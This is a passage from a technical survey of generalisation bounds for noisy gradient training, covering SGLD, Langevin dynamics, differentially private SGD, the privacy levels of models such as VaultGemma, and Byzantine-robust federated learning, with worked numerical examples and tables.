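summed over steps. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, this is at most βG²T/2, and Xu and Raginsky's theorem gives an expected gap of at most (G/2)·√(βT/n) for a loss in [0,1]. In the numerical example above it is 0.5, against 0.007 from stability.

Pensia and colleagues' bound loses the 1/n rate because it counts the entire gradient as information about the data, though most of the gradient would be much the same on another sample. Bounding I(S;W) by n times the KL divergence between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets restores that rate, as it did for the Gibbs posterior. Pensia and colleagues' bound, however, requires only a subgaussian evaluation loss, which need not be bounded.

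Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, drop the assumption of bounded gradients by letting the prior depend on part of the training set. The idea is easiest to follow with full gradients and a prior based on every example except the i-th. At each step the prior moves by the average gradient ḡ of the other n − 1 examples. The real step has a mean that differs by η·|gᵢ − ḡ|/n, where gᵢ is the gradient on the missing example. The one-step KL divergence is ηβ·|gᵢ − ḡ|²/(4n²), and the expected gap is at most

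(1/n)·√( (β/8) · Σ η·E|gᵢ − ḡ|² ).

Large gradients do not weaken the guarantee if they point in the same direction across examples. Futami and Fujisawa list the slower order √(T/n) for the general bound, which also covers minibatches.

Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*, go further by using the earlier part of the run. Draw n pairs of examples, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which one goes into the training set. The prior depends on the pairs but not on the tosses. As training proceeds, the steps so far make one example of a pair look more likely than the other, and the prior can weight the two gradients accordingly. If it gives probability p to the example actually in use, the one-step term becomes

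ηβ·(1 − p)²·|g_a − g_b|²/(4n²),

where g_a and g_b are the gradients on the pair. Once p is close to 1, further steps add almost nothing. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, note that experiments with these two data-dependent bounds gave the first, preliminary evidence that the gap of SGLD levels off during training.

Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, get a simpler formula by comparing the run with one in which a single example has zero gradient. For full gradients and an evaluation loss in [0,1],

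expected gap ≤ (√2/n)·√( β · Σ η·E g_t ),

where g_t is the average squared gradient length over the training examples at step t. This quantity shrinks late in training, so the bound hardly grows after that. In their experiments the sum was much larger when they replaced the training labels with random ones, which is also the case where a network that fits its data has a large gap. Their proof extends to minibatches, momentum and noise that is not Gaussian, such as Laplace noise.

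### Letting early differences fade

All the fast 1/n bounds above add up terms over time and never decrease, even though the noise should also erase the effect of early steps as a run converges.

Li and colleagues prove this for the Langevin diffusion when the training loss lies in [0,1] and weight decay of strength λ is added. The expected gap is at most

(2e^(4β)·G/n) · √( (β/λ)·(1 − e^(−λT/e^(8β))) ).

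For short runs this is at most 2G√(βT)/n. For long runs it levels off at 2e^(4β)·G·√(β/λ)/n, which is useless unless β is tiny. With n = 10,000, G = 1 and λ = 0.01, it levels off below 1 only for β under about 1.5.

Farghly and Rebeschini prove a similar result for SGLD itself, for a smooth loss with bounded gradients and weight decay. They track the Wasserstein distance between runs on S and S′ and use the randomness of the minibatches.

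1. With probability 1 − s/n, the minibatch of s examples does not contain the changed one. Both runs then follow the same dynamics, and a suitably modified Wasserstein distance shrinks by a factor e^(−η/C₁).
2. With probability s/n it does contain the changed example, and the distance grows by at most 2ηG.
3. Repeating this many times, the distance settles where growth and shrinkage balance, at about 2G·C₁·s/(n − s).

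Moving from continuous time to discrete steps adds an error of order √(ηd), so the 1/n rate needs a step size proportional to 1/(n²d). The argument also fails for full-batch training, because the two runs then follow different dynamics at every step.

The constant C₁ can make the guarantee very weak. If the loss has curvature at most M and λ is smaller than M, C₁ contains the factor exp(2βG²(M − λ)/λ²). For G = M = 1, λ = 0.1 and β = 100, this factor is e^18,000. If λ is at least M, the regularised loss is convex and the exponential factor disappears.

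For losses that are assumed only to be smooth and dissipative, with no bound on their gradients, Farghly and Rebeschini's bound is of order s/(n√η) + √η. It diverges as the step size η goes to zero, which is an artefact of the distance they use. The best choice, η proportional to 1/n, gives a rate of 1/√n.

Futami and Fujisawa remove the artefact by following the KL divergence between runs on two independent training sets. Each step multiplies the divergence by e^(−η/(4βc)), where c is the log-Sobolev constant of the Gibbs posterior, and adds at most η·(V + c₃). V measures how much the gradients on the two sets differ, and c₃ is a term left over from the proof, unrelated to stability. The gap is then of order √(min(T, 1)/n) for any step size below a fixed limit. They also show that such a loss has light enough tails under SGLD that the bound covers the gap in the training loss itself, without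 a separate assumption about its tails.

The bound is again exponential in β, through c. Any proof that relies on early differences dying away needs a rate for their decay, and for a loss with several valleys the provable rate is exponentially slow.

### A bound from the initial loss alone

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem because its argument requires only that a certain divergence never rises, regardless of how fast it falls.

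They study the Langevin diffusion with weight decay,

dW = −∇L_S(W) dt − (λ/β)·W dt + √(2/β) dB,

where L_S is any non-negative training loss. Its stationary distribution is the Gibbs posterior P_S whose prior π is a Gaussian with variance 1/λ. The initial weights also come from π. Let P_t be the distribution of the weights at time t.

1. The divergence KL(P_t ‖ P_S) never rises. Imagine a second run that starts from P_S and therefore stays distributed as P_S. Compare the two runs through the pair of weights at an earlier and a later time. Given the earlier weights, both runs move on by the same random rule, so this part cancels in the log-ratio, and the divergence between the pairs equals the divergence at the earlier time. Dropping the earlier weights cannot increase it, and what remains is the divergence at the later time. Harel and colleagues call this a generalised second law of thermodynamics.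 In particular, KL(P_t ‖ P_S) ≤ KL(π ‖ P_S).
2. By the Gibbs formula, log(P_S/π) = −β·L_S − log V(S), where V(S) is the normalising constant. Averaging over P_t gives KL(P_t ‖ π) = KL(P_t ‖ P_S) − β·E_(P_t) L_S − log V(S).
3. Averaging the same formula over π, with the sign reversed, gives KL(π ‖ P_S) = β·E_π L_S + log V(S).
4. Put 1 and 3 into 2. The terms with log V(S), which nobody can compute, cancel, and

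KL(P_t ‖ π) ≤ β·(E_π L_S − E_(P_t) L_S) ≤ β·E_π L_S.

So at every moment, the divergence from the prior is at most β times the amount by which training has lowered the loss so far. Write L₀ for E_π L_S, the expected training loss at initialisation. The PAC-Bayes bound then gives, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the data and for any evaluation loss in [0,1],

gap averaged over runs ≤ √( (β·L₀ + ln(1/ρ)) / (2n) ).

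The ln(1/ρ) term here differs only slightly from the log(2√n/ρ) term in the earlier PAC-Bayes bound. A version of that bound with a free parameter allows the change if the parameter can be set in advance from a known limit on L₀.

The bound does not depend on training time, the number of weights, gradient norms or a spectral gap. For two balanced classes and a network whose initial outputs are near zero, the cross-entropy L₀ is about ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The table uses this value with n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.05, and compares the bound with the step-by-step bound (G/n)·√(βT/2).

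| β | Initial-loss bound | Step-by-step bound, G²T = 1,000 | Step-by-step bound, G²T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 2.2 |

Whatever β is, the step-by-step bound is smaller than the initial-loss bound as long as G²T is below about n·L₀, which is 6,900 here. A run of 100,000 steps with η = 0.01 has T = 1,000, so the initial-loss bound is already smaller at G = 2.7. The step-by-step bound holds only on average over data sets, and it needs full gradients or enough noise to hide a single example.

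At β = n, which gives an ordinary Bayesian posterior, the initial-loss bound stays near 0.59 however large n becomes. Keeping the bound to 0.1 with n = 10,000 requires β to be at most about 280. When the training error is close to zero, Maurer's sharper PAC-Bayes inequality improves the rate in n from 1/√n to 1/n, up to a logarithm.

The same argument works for the single model that a run produces if the largest log-ratio replaces the average. The largest log-ratio to P_S also never rises, so the density of P_t is at most e^(β·max L_S) times the prior density, and L₀ in the bound becomes the largest possible initial loss. For a loss in [0,1], this is the bound derived in the Gibbs section for a single draw from P_S, and it now holds at every time. For cross-entropy with Gaussian initial weights, the loss may be unbounded, which makes the single-model bound infinite.

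### What the argument requires

The step size has to be infinitesimal because a positive step size shifts the stationary distribution away from P_S, as the previous section showed, and the shifted distribution rarely has a known formula. Harel and colleagues point out that a Metropolis–Hastings correction would fix this by rejecting some proposed steps so that the stationary distribution is exactly P_S.

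The regularisation has to match the initialisation. Weight decay of strength λ/β matches initial weights of variance 1/λ. Alternatively, the weights can start uniformly distributed over a box and reflect off its walls. A mismatch adds KL(P₀ ‖ π) to β·L₀. If the initial variance is half the matching value, the added term is 0.097 per weight, or 97,000 for a million weights, which makes the bound vacuous at n = 10,000. If only one layer is mismatched, only its weights contribute to this term.

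The matching weight decay is weak and does not explain the generalisation by itself. Its strength is 0.026 for a layer of width 256 with the standard initial variance of 1/256 and β = 10,000. Harel and colleagues also prove that constant-depth networks with weights restricted to the usual initial scale can still fit m arbitrarily labelled points using a number of weights proportional to m.

Finally, one must know a stationary distribution and be able to write it as a reweighting of π. This is possible for some noise levels that vary with the loss, but usually not for plain stochastic gradient descent, where the only noise comes from the minibatches. That noise differs between directions and may be absent in many of them, which can make the KL divergence infinite.

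A predictor can generalise poorly partway through training even if the initial and final distributions are both independent of the data. Harel and colleagues construct such a process, in which the generalisation gap partway through does not shrink even as n goes to infinity. The divergence from the initial to the stationary distribution is infinite in this example, so step 1 gives no useful bound.

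### Small experiments with binary labels

Harel and colleagues trained networks with discrete SGLD on image data sets whose labels they had merged into two classes. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images), they used a fully connected network with four hidden layers, about 366,000 weights, a step size of 0.01 and 60 passes through the data. The bounds in the table hold with probability 0.99.

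| β/n | MNIST: training error | Test error | Bound on gap | Fashion-MNIST: training error | Test error | Bound on gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.107 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.117 |
| 0.15 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.234 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.261 |
| 0.4 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.381 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.603 | 0.053 | 0.068 | 0.675 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.026 | 0.853 | 0.043 | 0.067 | 0.954 |
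| no noise | 0.0001 | 0.023 | above 1 | 0.025 | 0.068 | above 1 |

The training error plus the bound stays below 1/2, the error of random guessing, for β up to 0.4n on both data sets. The bounds are far from tight: on MNIST the measured generalisation gap is 0.009 at β = 0.03n, a twelfth of the bound, and 0.008 at β = 0.4n, about a fiftieth of the bound.

The model with the lowest guaranteed error (training error plus bound) has the highest test error. On MNIST, the guaranteed error is 0.21 at β = 0.03n and 0.28 at β = 0.15n, although the second network makes fewer than half as many test errors. Someone choosing β by the guarantee alone would therefore add far too much noise. Even at β = 0.4n, the test error is 0.036, compared with 0.023 without noise. On Fashion-MNIST the gap is smaller, with test errors of 0.072 with noise and 0.068 without.

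The tightest bound was for a convolutional network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. At the highest noise level, the bound was 0.059 and the measured gap was 0.029. The training error was 0.075 and the test error was 0.103, three times the 0.034 test error at the best noise level.

None of these numbers is a strict certificate, because the theorem covers the continuous process and the experiments used discrete steps of size 0.01. The theorem also does not imply that noise lowers the test error. Harel and colleagues expect noise to help mainly when a network cannot learn the task, since it then keeps the training error high and so prevents it from being misleading. A further experiment trained networks to predict the parity of three bits in a 70-bit string. Networks with β of at least n² overfitted, and those with β between 1.5n and 12n generalised better.

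## What does differentially private training guarantee about new data?

The step-by-step bounds for SGLD require a limit on the size of the gradients, which is usually not known in advance for a neural network. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, imposes a limit by shrinking every large gradient before adding noise. The resulting privacy guarantee requires no assumptions about the loss or the data distribution, but how much it implies about new data depends on ε.

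### How DP-SGD works

Each step of the algorithm has four parts.

1. Sampling. Each training example enters the batch independently with probability q, so the expected batch size is qn.
2. Clipping. The algorithm computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch. It scales any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C and leaves the shorter ones alone.
3. Noise. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
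4. Update. It divides the noisy sum by qn and takes an ordinary descent step.

Suppose a model has two weights, C = 1, σ = 1 and an expected batch size of 3, and a batch contains three examples with gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −2). Their lengths are 5, 0.5 and 2, so clipping turns them into (0.6, 0.8), (0.3, 0.4) and (0, −1), which add up to (0.9, 0.2). If the noise is (−0.5, 0.7), the noisy sum is (0.4, 0.9), and dividing by 3 gives the update direction (0.13, 0.30). Plain SGD would have used (1.1, 0.8). The noise has such a large effect only because the batch is tiny. With a batch of 500,000, noise with the same standard deviation would typically change each coordinate of the average by about 0.000002, which is why private training uses very large batches.

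The last component, accounting, adds up the privacy loss over all steps. A convenient unit is μ-Gaussian DP, which requires that telling S from S′ by looking at the output is at least as hard as telling a Gaussian with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. One step that always used the example would have μ = 1/σ, because the example moves the sum by at most C and the noise has standard deviation σC. Random sampling hides the example in most steps. For a small q and many steps K, the total is approximately

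μ ≈ q·√(K·(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

With n = 10,000, q = 0.01, σ = 1 and K = 1,000, μ is about 0.41, which corresponds to ε of about 1.6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles μ to 0.83 and raises ε to about 3.5. These figures compare a run that uses a given example with one that sets its gradient to zero. Replacing one example with another amounts to two such changes, so it doubles μ.

### The transfer theorem

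The swap argument bounds only the average generalisation gap of a private learner. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2021; results first appeared in 2015) reports that Frank McSherry had observed this connection between privacy and generalisation by 2008. A transfer theorem strengthens the average bound to a high-probability guarantee for everything a private procedure reports.

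In the theorem, an analyst asks a mechanism that holds the sample S for the average of some function f₁ with values in [0,1]. The analyst may use the answer a₁ to choose the next function f₂, and so on. A trained model is a special case with one question, where f is the model's loss and the answer is a report of its training error. The whole exchange has to be private, including the answers, so the mechanism cannot report the exact training error. With 10,000 examples, one example changes the training error by at most 0.0001, so noise of size 0.001 hides that change well.

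Dwork and colleagues proved the first version in 2015 by showing that privacy roughly preserves the moments of a sample average. For an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05 on a single question, their version requires δ of order 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. Bassily and colleagues used the monitor technique described earlier to prove a version that requires only δ of order 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, whatever the number of questions. They also reduced the sample needed for k adaptive questions at accuracy α from order √k/α^2.5 to order √k/α², up to logarithms, and showed that the link from privacy to generalisation has the best possible form up to constants, although the constants remained large.

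Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, dropped the monitor and obtained much better constants. Suppose the mechanism is (ε,δ)-DP and, except with probability ρ₀, all its answers lie within α of the averages on S. Then for any positive numbers c₁ and c₂, all the answers lie within

α + (e^ε − 1) + c₁ + 2c₂

of the true averages under D, except with probability ρ₀/c₁ + δ/c₂.

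For example, take ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁸, α = 0.01 and ρ₀ = 10⁻⁶. With c₁ = 10⁻⁴ and c₂ = 10⁻⁶, every answer is within 0.115 of the truth with probability 98%. The pure-DP bound from the earlier section, √(ε/2 + log(1/ρ)/(2n)), gives 0.22 for the same ε and ρ at n = 10,000, and it applies only when δ = 0.

### The resampling proof

Jung and colleagues prove the theorem with a thought experiment. Let the transcript be the full record of questions and answers.

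1. After the exchange ends, throw away S and draw a new data set S* from the distribution of S given the transcript. The pair (S*, transcript) has the same joint distribution as (S, transcript), so the answers are also within α of the averages on S*, except with probability ρ₀.
2. The answers were fixed before S* existed. If an answer were further than α + c₁ from the average that one expects on S*, it would miss the average on S* by more than α + c₁ in expectation. An error never exceeds α by more than 1, so Markov's inequality limits the probability of such a transcript to ρ₀/c₁. Privacy plays no role in this step.
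3. Privacy limits how much a transcript can reveal about a randomly chosen example. Learning that this example is x changes the probability of any set of transcripts by at most a factor e^ε, plus δ. By Bayes' rule, the transcript changes the distribution of the example equally little. The expected average on S* is therefore within e^ε − 1 + 2c₂ of the true average, except with probability δ/c₂.
4. Add the distances from steps 2 and 3.

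Step 3 and uniform generalisation both limit the shift in an observer's belief, but J averages this shift over outputs, whereas step 3 limits it for nearly every output. If δ = 0, the limit holds for every transcript, and e^ε − 1 improves to (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) because the probability of each value of the example changes by a factor between e^(−ε) and e^ε.

### The privacy levels of real language models

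The term e^ε − 1 exceeds 1/2, the error rate of a coin flip, once ε reaches 0.41, and it exceeds 1 once ε passes about 0.69. The published values of ε for language models are far higher.

| Training run | ε | Protected unit | e^ε − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, pretraining | 2 | 1,024 tokens | 6.4 |
| GPT-J 6B, private fine-tuning | 8 | 512 tokens | 2,980 |
| GPT-J 6B, weaker privacy | 16 | 512 tokens | 8.9 million |

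VaultGemma is a model with one billion weights that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. Two studies from autumn 2026 still used it as their privately pretrained model: *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), by Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, who also did the GPT-J fine-tuning, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). *JAX-Privacy* (2026), on Google's library for private training, reports that the company has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights.

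The generic bound is still weak with the sharper constant, which is 0.76 at ε = 2. The noisy memoriser from the earlier section shows that ε = 2 alone cannot guarantee a small gap, because at that ε it has a training error of 0.12 and a true error of 1/2. VaultGemma's guarantee is also weaker than it looks in the table, because its ε compares training on a sequence with training after that sequence is zeroed out. The swap argument instead replaces one sequence with another, and under that comparison ε is 4 and the sharper constant is 0.96.

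A useful generalisation bound would not make these models accurate. VaultGemma scores 39% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, against 61% for the comparable non-private Gemma 3 and 48% for the much older GPT-2 (VaultGemma Team, 2025). On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, VaultGemma scores 11% and Gemma 3 scores 40%. Ramesh and colleagues had GPT-J write Wikipedia articles on AI topics too recent for its pretraining data. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7% of its claims agreed with the source article, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The figure before fine-tuning was 32.9%, so fine-tuning at ε = 8 produced no measurable gain.

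The VaultGemma Team also tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training snippets and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, while every non-private Gemma model had some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that this test probably misses the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. In particular, under the guarantee, repeated copies of a sequence are separate units, and the training mixture can contain the same document up to seven times.

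### Typical outcomes and very rare ones

A private run can be much more stable than you would expect from its ε, because ε must cover extremely rare outcomes. VaultGemma's δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so its ε of 2 reflects events with a probability of about one in ten billion. Such events contribute almost nothing to the TV distance, which is what the expected generalisation gap depends on.

The VaultGemma Team published enough of its training settings to bound this distance. It used an expected batch size of 517,989, a noise multiplier of 0.614 and 100,000 steps. The data set has 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences, so q is about 0.00004.

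1. Compare the run with one that zeroes out a given sequence. In one step, the sequence shifts the noisy sum with probability q, by at most 1/σ standard deviations. Under the run without the sequence, the ratio of the two probabilities has mean 1 and mean square at most 1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).
2. Over K steps these factors multiply, so the variance of the overall ratio is at most (1 + q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1))^K − 1. For VaultGemma this is 0.0022.
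3. The TV distance is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, so it is at most half the standard deviation, or 0.023.
4. Replacing the sequence by another is two such changes, which gives 0.047.

VaultGemma's training is therefore uniformly stable with γ of at most about 0.05 for every loss in [0,1], whereas the generic limit for the same run is 0.96. The swap argument still needs independent examples, and VaultGemma's sequences are not quite independent because long documents span several sequences and some documents recur. For a document that occupies seven sequences, the limit of 0.05 rises to about 0.33.

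The transfer theorem can also give a much tighter bound with an (ε,δ) pair other than the published one. Every DP-SGD run satisfies many such pairs, with a larger δ for a smaller ε, and the theorem can use any of them. In the Gaussian approximation, VaultGemma's run has μ of about 0.09 under replacement and therefore satisfies (0.2, 0.0006)-DP. With c₂ = 0.012, the privacy terms in the theorem add up to about 0.25 at a failure probability of 5%, compared with 54 for the published pair. For limiting overfitting with a privacy guarantee, it is therefore better to have the noise multiplier, the sampling rate and the number of steps than a single ε.

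### Coupled runs, where the noise cancels

For well-behaved losses there is a second reason, which does not depend on the noise. If we run DP-SGD on S and on a neighbour S′ with the same initial weights, batch positions and noise, the noise cancels when we subtract one set of weights from the other.

If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size η is small enough, a gradient step on shared examples never moves the two sets of weights further apart. Only a batch with the changed example can do so, by at most 2ηC/(qn), and such a batch comes up with probability q. After K steps the expected distance is at most 2ηCK/n. If the gradients never exceed C, the loss changes by at most C times this distance, so

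γ ≤ 2ηC²K/n.

This is Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary SGD. It equals 0.002 when n = 10,000, C = 1, η = 0.01 and K = 1,000. The small DP-SGD run from the accounting example has the same n and K, and its ε of about 3.5 under replacement gives a generic limit of 0.94. The coupling bound would still be 0.002 without any noise, when ε is infinite.

The coupling bound limits only the distance between weights, so it applies to the smooth training loss but not to the 0-1 loss. It also fails for neural networks because their losses are not convex. Even when the loss is convex, clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any convex function, so the bound above assumes that no gradient is long enough to be clipped.

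### When the privacy loss stops growing

Standard accounting assumes that an observer sees the weights after every step, so the privacy loss grows with training. Developers usually release only the final weights, and two results show that the privacy loss for those weights can level off.

An example is full-batch SGLD at inverse temperature β on a loss with one weight and constant curvature m, where the gradients on datasets S and S′ differ by at most 2G/n.

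- Each step moves the means of the two runs apart by at most 2ηG/n, but the curvature shrinks the existing distance by a factor 1 − ηm. The distance therefore never exceeds 2G/(mn).
- The noise spreads the weights out until their standard deviation reaches about 1/√(βm).
- The final weights therefore have μ of at most about (2G/n)·√(β/m), however long the run is.

With n = 10,000, G = 1, β = 100 and m = 0.1, this limit is 0.006. Standard accounting gives 0.045 for a training time of T = 1,000 and 0.45 for T = 100,000.

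Chourasia, Ye and Shokri proved in 2021 that the privacy loss of noisy gradient descent converges to a constant for smooth, strongly convex losses. In 2022 Altschuler and Talwar showed that strong convexity isn't needed if the loss is convex and smooth and the weights are confined to a bounded set. If the set has diameter R, the privacy loss of the last iterate grows for roughly nR/(Gη) steps and then stays at about the same level. Two runs are never further apart than R, and the noise of the last steps can hide a difference of that size, whatever happened before. For n = 10,000, R = G = 1 and η = 0.01, the growth stops after about a million steps.

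Both results require a convex loss and a training history that is kept secret. The result of Bertazzi and colleagues allows some non-convex losses, but it gave an ε of about 800 in the earlier example. For deep networks, practitioners still usually use the calculation that counts every step.

### A risk bound and a privacy guarantee for clipped SGLD

Ideally, one would prove both privacy and low true error for the same algorithm. *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Ge, Huang and Wu, 2026) does this for SGLD with clipped gradients, but its error bound depends on assumed conditions.

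For privacy, they show that the run is approximately μ-Gaussian DP with

μ² = 2βC²T/n²,

where T is the sum of the step sizes. Half of μ² is βC²T/n², which is exactly the KL divergence that the previous section derived for full-batch SGLD, with the clipping threshold C in the place of G. The approximation needs a small sampling fraction and enough noise in each step.

The error bound comes from comparing SGLD with a process that has the same initial weights and noise but no gradients. The KL divergence between the two is at most β/4 times the sum of η times the mean squared length of the clipped minibatch gradient. A PAC-Bayes bound then limits the excess risk relative to the best possible predictor by three terms: the error of the best network in the class, the optimisation gap, and KL/n. The third term is of order KL/n instead of √(KL/n) because of an assumed Bernstein condition, under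 which a model with small excess risk also has small variance in its loss differences. If the unknown function has s derivatives and d inputs, a network of suitable size attains the best possible rate, n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors.

This rate assumes that SGLD reaches a training error close to the minimum and that β times the accumulated squared gradients grows at most logarithmically with n. Ge and colleagues do not prove the first assumption, and they acknowledge that the privacy guarantee does not imply the second. The clipping threshold alone gives KL ≤ βC²T/4, which makes the third term nμ²/8 in terms of μ. With n = 3,000 and μ = 1, that term is 375, and μ would have to be below 0.016 for privacy alone to push it below 0.1. The term is this large for the same reason that Pensia and colleagues' bound is weak, which is that the KL divergence depends on the entire gradient,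 while the privacy guarantee depends only on the influence of one example.

Ge and colleagues also calculate that, for the same μ, clipped SGLD can run for many more steps than DP-SGD, because its privacy loss grows with the sum of the step sizes rather than the number of steps. Their comparison keeps β fixed, which means SGLD adds more noise at each step. In their notation, the noise has standard deviation √(2η/β) for SGLD and η·√(2/β) for DP-SGD, so SGLD's is about 32 times larger when η = 0.001.

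In one experiment, a convolutional network with about 299,000 weights was trained on 3,000 MNIST digits. Its mean test accuracy was 97.5% with clipping alone, 97.3% with noise added at β ≈ 48,000 (about 16n) and 97.1% at β ≈ 29,000 (about 10n). A little noise therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but at β = 16n the initial-loss bound from the previous section would allow a gap of more than 4 for unclipped Langevin dynamics.

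### More noise can widen the gap when participants are malicious

All the bounds so far suggest that more noise makes the generalisation gap smaller or leaves it unchanged. But in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) found a setting in which more noise first makes the gap larger.

In their setting, several participants train one model together. Each honest participant computes a gradient on private data, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to a server. Up to f participants are malicious ("Byzantine") and may send anything. The server therefore uses a robust aggregation rule, which considers every group that leaves out f gradients and averages the group whose largest variance in any direction is smallest.

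For a convex, smooth loss, their bound on γ has three terms. The first is the ordinary coupling bound, which falls with the amount of data. The second comes from the attack alone, and the third grows in proportion to the noise level. The second and third terms vanish when there are no malicious participants (f = 0), so the bound then contains neither σ nor ε.

The cause is the interaction between the noise and the filter. Noise makes the honest participants' gradients differ more from one another, so the filter has to accept a wider range, and a malicious participant can send a gradient further from the true one without the filter removing it. This alone would only make training less accurate, but it makes training unstable if the malicious participants can react to a single training example. In the lower-bound construction, they use an honest participant's messages to test whether a particular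 example is in that participant's data, then send a harmful gradient that depends on the result.

Their success is the product of two factors, which react to noise in opposite ways.

- The damage that the filter lets through grows in proportion to the noise level.
- The chance of detecting the example depends on the privacy guarantee. While ε is at least of order √(log(1/δ)), detection works with a constant probability. With stronger privacy, this probability shrinks in proportion to ε.

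When privacy is weak, the instability grows with the noise, and Boudou and colleagues prove a matching lower bound under some technical conditions. The generic limit e^ε − 1 + δ also holds in this case, but it is vacuous. It becomes the tighter bound when privacy is strong, and the instability then goes to zero. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the change happens at an ε of order 3, and Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy levels usually lie in the weak-privacy range.

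The experiments testing this prediction used seven participants, each holding 200 examples, and noise levels spanning a factor of 256. With one malicious participant, the gap of logistic regression first rose with the noise and then fell, on both synthetic data and MNIST. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly but less regularly, and the theory does not cover it because its loss is not convex. In every round, the attack searched for the most damaging gradient that would pass the filter. It did not test for a particular example, so the experiments support the predicted shape of the curve more than the mechanism in the proof.

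## Where does the 1/√n rate come from, and what does it cost?

The generalisation gap of a Gibbs draw is at most β/(2n), which falls as 1/n if β stays fixed. But a fixed β also leaves a fixed amount of noise in the draw, so the training error never gets close to its minimum. A low true error therefore requires β to grow with n, and the best balance between the gap and the training error usually gives a rate of 1/√n.

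### The compromise for a finite list of models

Suppose there are K models with equal prior probabilities and a loss in [0,1]. The Gibbs posterior minimises the average training error plus KL(P ‖ π)/β. Always returning the model with the lowest training error is one of the distributions it competes with, and that distribution has a KL divergence of ln K from the prior. The average training error of the Gibbs draw is therefore at most (ln K)/β above the lowest one. The lowest training error is on average no higher than the true error of the best model, because that model is on the list. Adding the gap gives

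expected true error ≤ lowest true error + (ln K)/β + β/(2n).

The two added terms are equal at β = √(2n·ln K), where their sum has its minimum value, √(2·ln K/n). The table uses n = 10,000 and K = 1,000.

| β | Cost in training error, (ln K)/β | Limit on the gap, β/(2n) | Sum | Privacy, ε = 2β/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.138 | 0.0025 | 0.141 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.005 | 0.074 | 0.02 |
| 372 | 0.0186 | 0.0186 | 0.037 | 0.074 |
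| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |

With a hundred times as much data, the best β is ten times larger, and both the sum and ε are ten times smaller.

For a finite list, this rate doesn't require noise. If a learner always returns the model with the lowest training error, its output carries at most ln K of information about S, so its expected gap is at most √(ln K/(2n)), or 0.0186. It adds no excess training error, so its total is half that of the Gibbs draw. The noise adds privacy and lets the argument extend to infinitely many models. With d continuous weights, ln K is replaced by the KL divergence between the prior and a small neighbourhood of a good model, which is of order d·log β. The best sum is then of order √(d/n), up to logarithms. For a million weights and 10,000 examples, that is above 1.

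### Two other ways to get 1/√n

Ordinary sampling error also shrinks as 1/√n, but it does not depend on β, so adding noise does not reduce it. It appears as a separate term of order √(log(1/ρ)/n) in the high-probability bounds for stable learners.

The other source of the 1/√n rate is the form of the mutual-information bound, √(I(S;W)/(2n)), which falls as 1/√n only if the information stays constant as the data set grows. A Gibbs draw has I(S;W) ≤ β²/(2n), so at β = √n the information is at most 1/2 for every n, and the bound is 1/(2√n).

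A cruder limit on the information gives a slower rate. The first of Xu and Raginsky's bounds for the Gibbs posterior is √(β/n). At β = √n this is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound requires sixteen times as much data. The initial-loss bound of Harel and colleagues is also of order √(β/n), so it has the same rate at this β.

A loose bound also leads to a worse choice of β. Someone who relied on √(β/n) alone in the example with 1,000 models would minimise √(β/n) + (ln K)/β, which reaches its minimum of 0.167 at β ≈ 124. They would add three times as much noise as necessary and get a guarantee four and a half times weaker.

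### The slower rate for SGLD

Raginsky and colleagues' theorem for SGLD contains a Gibbs gap of order (β+d)²/(λ*n) and a temperature cost of order d·log(β+1)/β. Suppose the number of weights d and the spectral gap λ* stay fixed while n grows, and the chain runs long enough for the sampling error to be negligible. For large β the two terms are about β²/(λ*n) and d/β, ignoring the logarithm. They balance at β of order (dλ*n)^(1/3), and their sum is then of order

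d^(2/3)/(λ*n)^(1/3).

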